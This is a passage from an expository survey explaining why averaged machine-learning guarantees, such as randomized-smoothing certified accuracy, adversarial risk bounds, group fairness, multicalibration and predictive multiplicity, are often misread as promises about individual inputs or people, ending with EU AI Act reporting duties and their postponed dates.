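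$$R^{\mathrm{adv}}_r = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-X\|\le r} \ell(f(x'),Y)\Big],$$

and a generalization bound can limit it from a sample, as it limits the average risk $R$.

| Statement | Averaged over | What a user with a new input $x$ may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate at $x$ with radius $r$ | No other inputs | The prediction stays the same within $r$ of $x$, but it may be wrong |
| Certified accuracy of 49% at $r$ | The test inputs | If $x$ comes from the same distribution, there is about a 49% chance that the model is right about it and can certify radius $r$ |
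| Adversarial risk of at most 20% at $r$ | All inputs, with the worst change to each | Nothing about $x$ itself; an opponent can cause errors on at most 20% of random inputs |

### From noisy votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, compute certificates for networks of any design. They build a smoothed classifier from an ordinary classifier $f$. At an input $x$, the smoothed classifier returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every pixel of $x$.

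Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the noisy copies vote. The procedure uses 100 copies to guess the winning class, then runs 100,000 more and counts how many get that class. An exact binomial bound, like Langford's but applied to votes instead of held-out cases, turns the count into a lower limit $p_A$ on the winning class's probability. If $p_A$ is above one half, the certified radius is

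$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. The distance is the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies vote for "cat". The lower limit is then 0.99 at 99.9 percent confidence, and since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.326$, the radius is about 1.16.

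To see where the formula comes from, suppose someone moves the image by a distance $s$. The noisy copies move with it, and some may cross into regions where $f$ gives another class. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to the move, which leaves the winning class with a probability of

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - s/\sigma\big).$$

In the example, "cat" keeps at least 63 percent after a move of 1.0. At 1.16 this lower bound falls to 50 percent, and another class could win. The proof requires no assumptions about $f$.

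The 99.9 percent confidence is over the noise drawn for this one image, so it doesn't depend on other images or on where this one came from. The certificate is therefore a full per-input guarantee, but only for this image. Certifying another image requires classifying noisy copies of it, which took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. Using fewer copies gives a smaller radius. With only 100 copies, all given the same label, the lower limit is 0.93 and the radius is 0.75.

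According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. RRISE replaces the votes with a network that predicts their outcome, then corrects the predictions with a single conformal calibration. This takes much less compute, but if the guarantee is only marginal, as in ordinary conformal prediction, some images could get radii that are too large, and the user couldn't tell which.

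### A constant prediction can be wrong

A certificate doesn't depend on the true label, so it can't show that the prediction is correct. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that ignores its input and picks the same class 75 percent of the time. With $\sigma = 0.5$, smoothing certifies a radius of about 0.34 for every image. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, this classifier would be right about 10 percent of the time.

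An image that someone has already altered can also get a certificate, for the wrong class. Cullen and colleagues conclude that users can't tell from the existence of a certificate whether an attack has taken place. The radius can still help a user who knows how far an attacker could have moved the image. If an image arrives with a radius of 1.16, any original that would have received a different answer must be at least 1.16 away, so an attacker who couldn't move it that far didn't change the answer. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but users seldom know an attacker's limits.

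How distance is measured also matters. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An attacker who changes each value by 8 brightness levels out of 255 moves the image an $\ell_2$ distance of about 12, roughly ten times the example's radius of 1.16. Spread evenly, that radius allows a change of less than one level per value. A small rotation can also move an image much further than 1.16, so it is unlikely to be covered either.

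### Certified accuracy in 2019 and now

Cohen and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 49 percent on 500 ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. The same classifier correctly classified 67 percent of the unaltered images, so it classified roughly 18 percent correctly without a certificate of that size. With more noise, certified accuracy was 37 percent at a radius of 1.0 and 12 percent at 3.0.

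Researchers have since reported better results. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) first remove the noise with an image-generating model and train the classifier to cope with the mistakes this introduces. They report new records on ImageNet and two smaller benchmarks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled certifiable networks to between one and two billion parameters without using noise. They improved on earlier networks of that type by up to 8 percent at a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet.

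The highest figures need more caution. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result in the comparison | 69.8% | 29.2% |
| New method, Laplace noise | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| New method, uniform noise | 86.1% | 81.0% |

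The new method calculates the effect of the noise on a locally linear approximation of the network instead of counting votes. If the real network is more sensitive than the approximation, the radii can be too large.

A rough check supports this doubt. If the noise on each pixel is uniform between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, an $\ell_1$ change of size $r$ alters any class probability by at most $r/(2\lambda)$. By this argument, even a unanimous vote can't certify a radius above $\lambda$, so a radius of 3.0 needs noise of at least ±3 on every pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, such noise would obscure most pictures, and a classifier seems very unlikely to recognise 81 percent of them. These figures are estimates, not proofs, until someone bounds the approximation error.

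### Bounds on adversarial risk

An image that counts towards certified accuracy has a worst-case loss of zero within the radius, so the share of images that don't count is an upper estimate of adversarial risk. At radius 0.5, 255 of the 500 images don't count, and the test set bound limits adversarial risk to about 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This assumes the 500 images are a random sample and ignores the small chance of false certificates.

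Other bounds start from the training cases. *S2O* (2026) describes PAC-Bayesian bounds that use a robust margin loss, which counts a training case as correct only if the model correctly classifies every point in the ball around it. *Does Order Matter* (2026) studies the robust generalization gap, the difference between adversarial risk and the same quantity on the training cases. Both quantities are averages over inputs. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) calls its bounds on adversarial risk "certificates", although Cohen and colleagues use that word for a statement about one image.

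The mass bound applies here too, so a 1 percent limit still allows a group with 1 percent of the probability mass in which an adversary can cause an error on every input.

### Errors close to almost every input

A model can have a very low error rate and still misclassify a point close to almost every input. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studies a task simple enough to analyse. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the model has to tell which sphere the point is on.

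Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that the model gets wrong, and $n$ the number of dimensions. For any model, the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With $\mu = 1$ percent and $n = 500$, this is $2.326/22.4$, or about 0.10. Among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the two closest were 1.25 apart.

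The reason is geometric. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere has a standard deviation of only 0.045, so nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. An older theorem shows that errors are furthest from the other points, on average, when they form a cap around a pole. But a cap with 1 percent of the surface starts only 0.10 above the equator, so even then the errors are close to almost every point on the sphere.

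Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network on 50 million points and tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere. It made no errors, so its error rate on the inner sphere is at most 3 in 10 million, at 95 percent confidence. But a search that followed the network's gradients found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on that sphere. The formula leaves little room for improvement, since even at an error rate of 1 in 10 million, the average distance to the nearest error is at most 0.23.

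In another experiment, they started a simpler network at a solution with no errors. Further training lowered the average loss, but the worst-case loss rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps the search found errors again.

Real images are not spread uniformly over a sphere. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1 percent of the images but lay an average distance of 6.6 from the digits. For a real network with 0.7 percent error, the average distance was 1.3. So the geometry of MNIST would allow much more robust models at the same error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

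### Gaps between classes

The usual way to lower adversarial risk is adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered in the most harmful way allowed. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applied it to CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel value. The trained model's error rate under attack was 56.4 percent on average, but 34.3 percent for cars and 82.7 percent for cats. Before adversarial training, the attack had succeeded on every image, so the training protected about two thirds of the cars and one sixth of the cats. It also raised the error rate on unaltered cat images from 11 to about 34 percent.

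Rarity can't explain this gap, because CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class. Xu and colleagues analyse two classes with bell-shaped distributions, one more spread out than the other. They prove that, compared with the linear classifier with the lowest ordinary risk, the one with the lowest adversarial risk makes more ordinary errors on the spread-out class and fewer on the compact one.

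Errors under attack can follow the same pattern. Suppose one class has scores around −2 with a standard deviation of 1, another has scores around 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and an attacker can shift any score by 1.

| Threshold chosen to minimise | Compact class, error under attack | Spread-out class, error under attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors (−0.34) | 25% | 25% | 25.3% |
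| Errors under attack (0.24) | 11% | 35% | 23.0% |

The robust threshold improves the average by about 2 points but makes the spread-out class 10 points worse.

Xu and colleagues reduced the gap between classes by giving the weaker classes more weight and training them against larger changes to the images. The worst class's error under attack fell from 82.7 to 69.5 percent, and the average fell from 56.4 to 52.7 percent. The average error on unaltered images rose from 15.5 to 17.0 percent. They report similar gaps for randomized smoothing.

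More recent work treats the classes as declared groups. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) trains against the worst weighting of the classes, and *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) derives a generalization bound for the worst class's error under attack. *GF-Score* (2026) measures the gaps in an existing model without retraining it or running attacks. Per-class figures are useful to a developer, but a user with a new photograph can't simply look up the error rate for its class, because she is using the model to find out the class.

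### When someone chooses the input

An average weights each input by how often it occurs, but an attacker has no reason to choose inputs at those frequencies. The network in the sphere experiment would almost never fail on random points, but anyone who runs the search can make it fail repeatedly.

Adversarial risk accounts for an attacker who alters the input, but it still averages over starting inputs. An attacker who sends images to a content filter can also choose the starting image. Cullen and colleagues point out that the defender has to stop every attempt, because the attacker needs only one success. At a certified accuracy of 49 percent, the chance that ten random images are all correctly classified and certified is $0.49^{10}$, or less than 1 in 1,000. Even at 99 percent, an attacker with 300 random images has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that is misclassified or uncertified.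 Such an image may still resist attack, but certified accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will.

Results against particular attacks are even weaker evidence. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a detector of malicious network traffic with attacks designed against a different model. Accuracy under attack was always above certified accuracy, by up to 30 points on one dataset. The paper takes this margin as a sign that the certificates are cautious, but it could also mean that the attacks were weak. The attacks and the certificates also used different norms, and the paper calls the comparison a consistency check, not a proof.

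### Two claims reworded

Cohen and colleagues' abstract reports a "certified top-1 accuracy of 49% under adversarial perturbations" with an $\ell_2$ norm below 0.5. A reader with one photograph might take this to mean that the classifier withstands such changes, or that it has a 49 percent chance of withstanding each attack. A version limited to what they showed would be:

For 49 percent of 500 ImageNet test images, the smoothed classifier was correct and a procedure certified that no change to the image with an $\ell_2$ norm below 0.5 would alter its answer. The procedure has at most a 0.1 percent chance of error per image.

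*RRISE* describes smoothing as giving guarantees that "hold for any perturbation, no matter its source, within a prescribed radius". This is correct about the source of the change, but it doesn't state what the guarantee covers, and "prescribed" could suggest that the user sets the radius. A more exact version would be:

If the votes for an input certify a radius, then, with the stated confidence, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer, right or wrong, to every version of that input within that radius. Some inputs get a very small radius or none.

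Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" leads users to drop other security measures. They argue that even if researchers write for experts who know the limits, less technical people also rely on these claims when deciding whether to use a system.

### Certificates computed while the system runs

Defenders of certification can reply that the per-input reading is correct if the system computes a certificate for each input as it arrives. With randomized smoothing, computing each certificate is slow, and an attacker can exploit the failure probability by retrying. If each attempt draws fresh noise and has up to a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate, 1,000 attempts with the same image have up to a 63 percent chance of producing at least one false certificate.

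Lipschitz networks avoid both problems. A network has a Lipschitz bound $K$ if moving the input by a distance $s$ changes its output by at most $Ks$. In the simplest case, the sign of the output $f(x)$ decides between two classes, so the prediction can't change within a radius of

$$r = \frac{|f(x)|}{K}.$$

With an output of 0.8 and $K = 1$, the radius is 0.8. The developer establishes $K$ once. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate then takes no more computation than a single run of the network. It involves no random votes, so repeated attempts don't help an attacker.

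It is hard to keep $K$ small without making the network useless. The simplest way to find $K$ is to multiply the layers' bounds, but ten layers with a bound of 2 each give 1,024, even if the whole network is much less sensitive. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson keep each layer's bound at 1 by using matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports certificates fast enough for real-time use in a task where the model labels every pixel. It also reports that it is hard to make such networks perform as well as smoothing with many noisy copies.

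The reply is correct for the claim that the prediction is constant near $x$. A certificate computed for a specific input holds even if an attacker chose that input, because it doesn't average over inputs. The impossibility theorem for conditional coverage doesn't apply, because it concerns unknown labels, and the developer can compute how the model behaves near $x$. A car could be programmed to act on its reading of a road sign only when the certified radius exceeds the largest change it needs to withstand, and to slow down otherwise.

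The car can misread a sign even when its prediction is certified. The developer can measure how often certified predictions are right by testing them on labelled signs, but the result is again an average, and it doesn't apply to signs an attacker has selected.

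## How group fairness guarantees are read as promises to individuals

A bank that accepts men and women at the same rate has matched two averages, but a woman it rejects may think this means her sex made no difference. She could be wrong. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If half of the applicants are black, half are white, and each half contains as many men as women, the classifier accepts men and women at the same rate. Yet it rejects every black woman and would have accepted her if she were a man.

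| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White applicants | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women apply for a loan, and the lender approves every black man and white woman and rejects everyone else. Separate audits by sex and by race find no gap, because the approval rate is 50 percent for each sex and each race. Yet a black woman has no chance of getting the loan, while a black man with the same finances is certain to get it. Comparing false positive rates wouldn't reveal this either. If half of the applicants in each of the four groups deserve a loan, those rates are also 50 percent for each sex and each race.

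Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It doesn't require bad intent, since they found similar violations after applying standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes later experiments in which common fairness methods often met their constraints for single attributes but substantially violated them for combinations of attributes.

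### Searching for an unfair combination

An auditor can check combinations as well. Let $A$ be the overall acceptance rate and $A_g$ the rate in group $g$. Kearns and colleagues require

$$p_g\,|A_g - A| \le \gamma$$

for every group in some large, structured family, such as all combinations of protected attributes. In the example, each cell has mass 0.25 and a gap of 50 points, so the product is 0.125. They multiply by the group mass because no sample can reveal the acceptance rate of a very small group.

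This weighting has the same effect as the mass bound. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the gap can be at most 2 points for a group that makes up half the population, but up to 50 points for a group that makes up 2 percent. A person in a small group may therefore get very little protection, even from a guarantee that covers billions of groups.

There can realistically be billions of groups, since definitions that require, exclude or ignore each of 20 yes-or-no attributes produce $3^{20}$ groups, or about 3.5 billion. The amount of data needed is still manageable. About 130,000 random cases are enough to estimate the share of people who both belong to a group and get accepted, within 1 percentage point and with 95 percent confidence for all the groups at once. The computation is harder, because every additional attribute triples the number of groups to check.

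Could a cleverer auditor find the worst group without trying them all? Kearns and colleagues show that this task is equivalent to a well-known learning problem. Suppose the classifier accepts half of all applicants, and someone tries to guess its decisions from membership of $g$ alone. The better of the two possible guessing rules is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\,p_g\,|A_g - A|.$$

In the example, guessing "accepted" for black men and "rejected" for everyone else is right for 75 percent of applicants. Finding an unfair group is therefore equivalent to finding a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions better than chance, which theorists call weak agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always solve this problem in time polynomial in the number of attributes, even when the groups are simple combinations of attributes.

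This result concerns the worst case, and ordinary learning methods often find good rules in real data. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression as the auditor when they trained classifiers on a dataset about communities and crime. The classifiers had approximately equal false positive rates across all groups that a linear threshold on 18 protected attributes can define. If such an audit finds a group with a large gap that persists in fresh data, the classifier is unfair to that group, but an audit that finds no such group may have missed one.

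Equal acceptance rates also do not show whether a decision was right. A bank that tossed a coin for every applicant would meet the condition for every possible group, with $\gamma = 0$, while ignoring everyone's finances.

### Scores that are calibrated in every group

Many systems produce a score instead of a decision. In an example from *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), a hospital uses a risk score to choose which patients get a follow-up visit. The score is calibrated if, among patients with a score of 0.3, about 30 percent have the bad outcome it predicts, and likewise for every other score.

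Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stronger condition, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). The score must be calibrated within every declared group at the same time. Write $s(x)$ for the score, and let $Y$ be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if not. One version of the condition is

$$\max_g \sum_v \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{X \in g,\ s(X) = v\}\,(Y - v)\big]\Big| \le \varepsilon.$$

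For each group and each score $v$, this measure multiplies the gap between $v$ and the actual rate by the share of the population that has this score and belongs to the group, then adds up the results. The average gap within a group can therefore be as large as $\varepsilon/p_g$, so small groups again get the weakest protection.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients the same score, 0.3, and 300 of them return to hospital within a year:

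| Patients who return | Diabetic | Not diabetic |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | 70 of 100 | 50 of 300 |
| 70 or younger | 20 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

Among all patients over 70, 120 of 400 return, or 30 percent. Among all diabetics, 90 of 300 return, also 30 percent. If the declared groups are everyone, patients over 70, and diabetics, the score is perfectly multicalibrated, even though 70 percent of diabetics over 70 return.

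Now suppose the hospital adds diabetics over 70 to the list of groups. The correction algorithm looks for a group and a score at which the actual rate differs from the score, moves those patients' scores to the actual rate, and searches again:

1. Diabetics over 70 with a score of 0.3 return at a rate of 70 percent, so their score rises to 0.70.
2. The patients over 70 who still have a score of 0.3 are the 300 without diabetes. They return at a rate of 17 percent, so their score falls to 0.17.
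3. The diabetics who still have a score of 0.3 are the 200 younger ones. Their rate is 10 percent, and their score falls to 0.10.
4. The remaining 400 patients return at a rate of 40 percent, so their score rises to 0.40.

After the fourth step, no declared group has a gap at any score. In larger problems, one correction can create a gap in an overlapping group, but the algorithm still stops, for much the same reason as Tosh and Hsu's list of instructions. Each correction lowers the average squared error of the scores by the share of patients it affects times the square of the gap. In the first step, this is $0.1 \times 0.4^2 = 0.016$. If the algorithm corrects only gaps of at least 5 points that affect at least 1 percent of patients, it makes at most 40,000 corrections.

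To use the result on new patients, the developer has to save the corrections. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes keeping them in a list and applying them to each new prediction in the same order. It also mentions a looser definition, under which a small share of each group may have badly calibrated scores. The experiments use the stricter definition because checking the looser one directly would require searching an enormous number of subsets.

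### What multicalibration gives a member of several groups

A 75-year-old diabetic now has a score of 0.70, which matches the return rate among people who share both traits. But suppose that 50 of the 100 older diabetics smoke, and that all 50 smokers return but only 20 of the 50 non-smokers do. A score of 0.70 is then too low for the smokers and too high for the non-smokers, who return at a rate of 40 percent. The guarantee covers each of her declared groups and every combination on the list, but scores for an unlisted combination can be as badly calibrated as those for her combination were before.

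Multicalibration has an important advantage over equal acceptance rates. Rothblum and Yona note that the best possible predictor satisfies it for any choice of groups. If every patient's score were the true probability given the record, the scores would be calibrated in every group that the record can define. Adding groups therefore never forces a developer to make predictions worse on purpose. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that any collection of large groups has a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

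Multicalibration can require more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of cases needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and the number of groups may grow as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. For ordinary calibration, or for a fixed number of groups, it grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about eight times as much data instead of four. Even more data is needed for scores that report several quantities when one is defined in terms of another, such as a mean and a variance. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) finds rates of $1/\varepsilon^4$ and $1/\varepsilon^5$ in its examples with two and three levels, so halving the error takes 16 or 32 times as much data.

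*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* gives an efficient algorithm that achieves the $1/\varepsilon^3$ rate if the developer has a method for finding the best-fitting rule in a class. It also proves that estimating the multicalibration error of an existing predictor can be computationally harder than learning a multicalibrated one. An outside auditor checking someone else's predictor may therefore face a harder computational problem than the developer did.

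How much a multicalibration correction helps depends on the starting model. In experiments reported in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), the correction generally reduced the multicalibration error left by ordinary training, but sometimes that error was already so small that correcting it gained almost nothing. It seems sensible to measure the error on held-out cases before applying a correction.

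### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues took a different approach in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). Their condition, individual fairness, has no groups. It requires that similar people get similar treatment, and so it needs a metric $d(x, x')$ that measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand. If $h(x)$ is the probability that the system accepts a person with record $x$, the condition is

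$$|h(x) - h(x')| \le d(x, x') \quad \text{for every pair } x, x'.$$

Two loan applicants at a distance of 0.05 can differ in their chances of approval by at most 5 percentage points. If the metric ignores race and sex, a black woman is at distance zero from a white woman with the same finances, so the bank must give them the same chance and cannot gerrymander against her. This is a promise to each person about how the system will treat her compared with anyone else, but it does not guarantee a correct decision, since a bank that rejects everyone also satisfies the condition.

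Individual fairness requires treating similar people similarly, so someone has to supply a metric of similarity. People who disagree about a loan decision will often disagree about which applicants are alike. Kearns and colleagues consider such additional assumptions the main drawback of individual notions of fairness. Learning from a sample is also difficult because the requirement also applies to people outside the sample, and a developer can't check a rare applicant who isn't in it.

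Rothblum and Yona therefore relaxed the condition in an earlier paper, *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018). They allow a small tolerance $\gamma$ and a small share $\eta$ of violations among random pairs:

$$\Pr\big(|h(X) - h(X')| > d(X, X') + \gamma\big) \le \eta.$$

They show that a predictor that meets this condition on a large enough sample will approximately meet it in the population, and they give efficient learning algorithms for linear and logistic predictors. But the relaxed condition averages over pairs, so the violations can fall on a small group. A group that makes up a fraction $p$ of the population appears in a fraction $2p - p^2$ of random pairs, so a group that makes up 1 percent of applicants appears in 1.99 percent of pairs. If $\eta$ allows violations in 2 percent of pairs, the system can treat every member of that group unfairly relative to everyone else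 and still meet the condition.

The allowance can be even more generous than this, because pairs of dissimilar people can't violate the condition. Suppose each applicant resembles only 1 percent of the others, and the metric sets no limit for the remaining pairs. Only 1 percent of random pairs can then violate the condition, so $\eta = 0.01$ permits unfair treatment in every pair that the condition was supposed to protect. A developer could make the figure more informative by measuring violations only among similar pairs, but a small enough group could still bear all of them.

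### Whose probability is 70 percent?

A patient who hears that her score is 70 percent will probably read this as her own chance of returning to hospital. Calibration means that about 70 percent of all patients with that score return. Her own outcome will be 1 if she returns and 0 if she doesn't, and *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that a prediction for a single case can be approximately calibrated only if it is close to 0 or 1.

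Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that it affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can differ between them. In the hospital example, a 75-year-old diabetic smoker belongs to groups with rates of 30 percent (patients over 70), 70 percent (diabetics over 70) and 100 percent (diabetic smokers over 70). Choosing the narrowest class doesn't solve the problem, because that class contains only her.

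Hájek treats conditional probability as basic, so a probability for her is complete only when it states its condition, as in "70 percent, given that she is over 70 and diabetic." The three figures then don't conflict, because each has a different condition. This doesn't settle which figure should guide her decision, but one that uses more relevant information is usually better, as long as enough cases support it.

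Dawid also ties individual risk to a stated body of information. He asks whether Angelina Jolie or her doctors were right to read the 87 percent figure for carriers of her faulty gene as her own risk. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* answers that they were, though it adds that this risk depends on a model and is something people construct rather than discover. That seems a fair description of the number, but it means that another model may give the same woman a different risk.

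### Equally accurate models that disagree about one person

If two classifiers are each wrong on 10 percent of cases but err on different people, they disagree about 20 percent of the population. Researchers call such disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found it in medical models across all the datasets and network designs it tested, though the extent varied considerably. For some patients, the diagnosis depended on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run.

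Scores can also vary because developers want to predict probabilities but have to train on outcomes that either happened or didn't, as George, Needell and Ustun (2025) point out in *Observational Multiplicity*. If 100 earlier patients with the same record each had a 70 percent chance of returning, the number who returned would usually be between 61 and 79. A model that learned the rate from those 100 could give the next such patient any score from 61 to 79 percent, even though nothing about her had changed.

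Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a way to report such disagreement for each person. The developer trains many models and keeps those whose accuracy is close to the best. If $n_1$ of them accept a person with record $x$ and $n_0$ reject her, the conflict ratio is

$$c(x) = \frac{\min(n_1, n_0)}{n_1 + n_0}.$$

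The ratio is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. If 60 of 200 models reject an applicant, her ratio is 0.3.

The measured conflict ratio depends on how the developer obtains the models. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half of the points had random labels, so the true conflict ratio for those points was 0.5. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 points, varying only the settings and the seed. The trees mostly made the same predictions, even on the unpredictable points, so a developer would have judged many arbitrary predictions to be reliable. When they trained only 200 trees, each on a different random resample of the data, the ratios were close to their true values. An experiment that predicted employment from census survey data showed a similar pattern.

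These experiments used a loose closeness threshold. In the employment task, the best tree was right 77.6 percent of the time, and the set included any tree within 10 percentage points of it. An applicant has a much weaker complaint if the model that would have accepted her is right only 68 percent of the time. A narrower threshold would leave less disagreement. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the overlap between the competing models' predictions matters, not the number of models. Multiplicity may therefore be far less severe than a worst-case analysis suggests.

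A low conflict ratio isn't evidence that the prediction is correct. If none of the models has data on whether a patient smokes, they may all make the same wrong prediction. The ratio is more useful as a warning when it is high, because it then identifies people whose outcome depended on the choice of model.

### Using a disagreement to correct the models

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein agree in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) that nobody can know an individual probability. But they argue that two parties with access to the same data never have to accept a large disagreement between their scores, because the disagreement shows where to test them.

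Suppose a first model gives a clearly higher score than a second to 1,000 patients in all, and their scores average 70 percent from the first model and 40 percent from the second. If 420 of them return to hospital, the first model is 28 points too high on average and the second is 2 points too low. The owner of the first model can lower its scores for these patients by 28 points, which reduces its average squared error on them by about 0.08. The owners of both models then look for another set of patients on which the corrected models disagree.

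This has to end. Suppose the scores differ by at least $\varepsilon$ for a share $\eta$ of the population. In at least half of these cases, the same model gives the higher score. On those patients, the two average scores are at least $\varepsilon$ apart, so at least one model misses the actual rate by $\varepsilon/2$ or more. Correcting it lowers its squared error over the whole population by at least

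$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\eta\,\varepsilon^2}{8}.$$

The squared errors of the two models add up to at most 2, so there can be at most $16/(\eta\varepsilon^2)$ corrections. After the last correction, the two models' scores differ by $\varepsilon$ or more for less than a fraction $\eta$ of people. Two models that differ substantially for many people can't both be as good as possible, and the parties can improve at least one of them with data that both accept.

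This is a good answer to the objection that choosing between two very different scores is arbitrary, but it offers less assurance to a single patient. With $\eta = 0.05$, the models may still disagree about every member of a group that is 4 percent of the population. They may also agree and be wrong. If two models gave all 1,000 patients in the calibration example a score of 0.3, there would be nothing to reconcile, even though diabetics over 70 returned at a rate of 70 percent.

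Two models can lead to different decisions about a person even when their scores nearly match. If a hospital offers follow-up visits to patients with a score of at least 0.50, a patient who scores 0.49 under one model and 0.51 under another gets a visit only under the second. Frohnapfel and colleagues measure this multiplicity in decisions, since their models give yes-or-no answers.

### What EU law requires providers to report

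The European Union's AI Act uses the phrase "specific persons", which sounds like a duty to report performance for individuals. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 13* requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the organisations that use it instructions. These must state the system's expected accuracy and, "when appropriate, its performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" on which the provider intends it to be used. The Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider's technical documentation to include "degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" as well as the overall expected accuracy.

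Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that providers must evaluate performance for specific individuals, and they suggest conflict ratios as one way to comply. But they omit the words "or groups of persons" when quoting these two provisions. Under the full wording, a provider that reports accuracy by age group could reasonably claim to have complied, and "when appropriate" may excuse some providers from reporting even that in their instructions. No case law yet settles the question. Frohnapfel and colleagues also note that the Act gives no criteria for selecting the individuals, and that their proposal to let users check conflict ratios for everyone affected goes beyond users' current obligations.

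Even on their reading, a conflict ratio would be an odd measure of accuracy for one person, because it only records whether models agree. The group reading also leaves a gap, because neither provision specifies which groups a provider must report. A provider could publish figures by sex and by race but leave out the combinations in which Kearns and colleagues found the problem. The provisions also set no maximum error rate for any group. Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the European standards bodies are still working out how to measure it.

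These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, the date Frohnapfel and colleagues give, but the EU has since postponed them in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports its publication on 24 July 2026. The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) sets two new dates, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms them:

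| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amended law also eases the duties of some providers. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may give the Annex IV information on a simplified form. For regulated products, the Commission may limit specific requirements, including those of Article 13, where other EU product law already gives equivalent protection.

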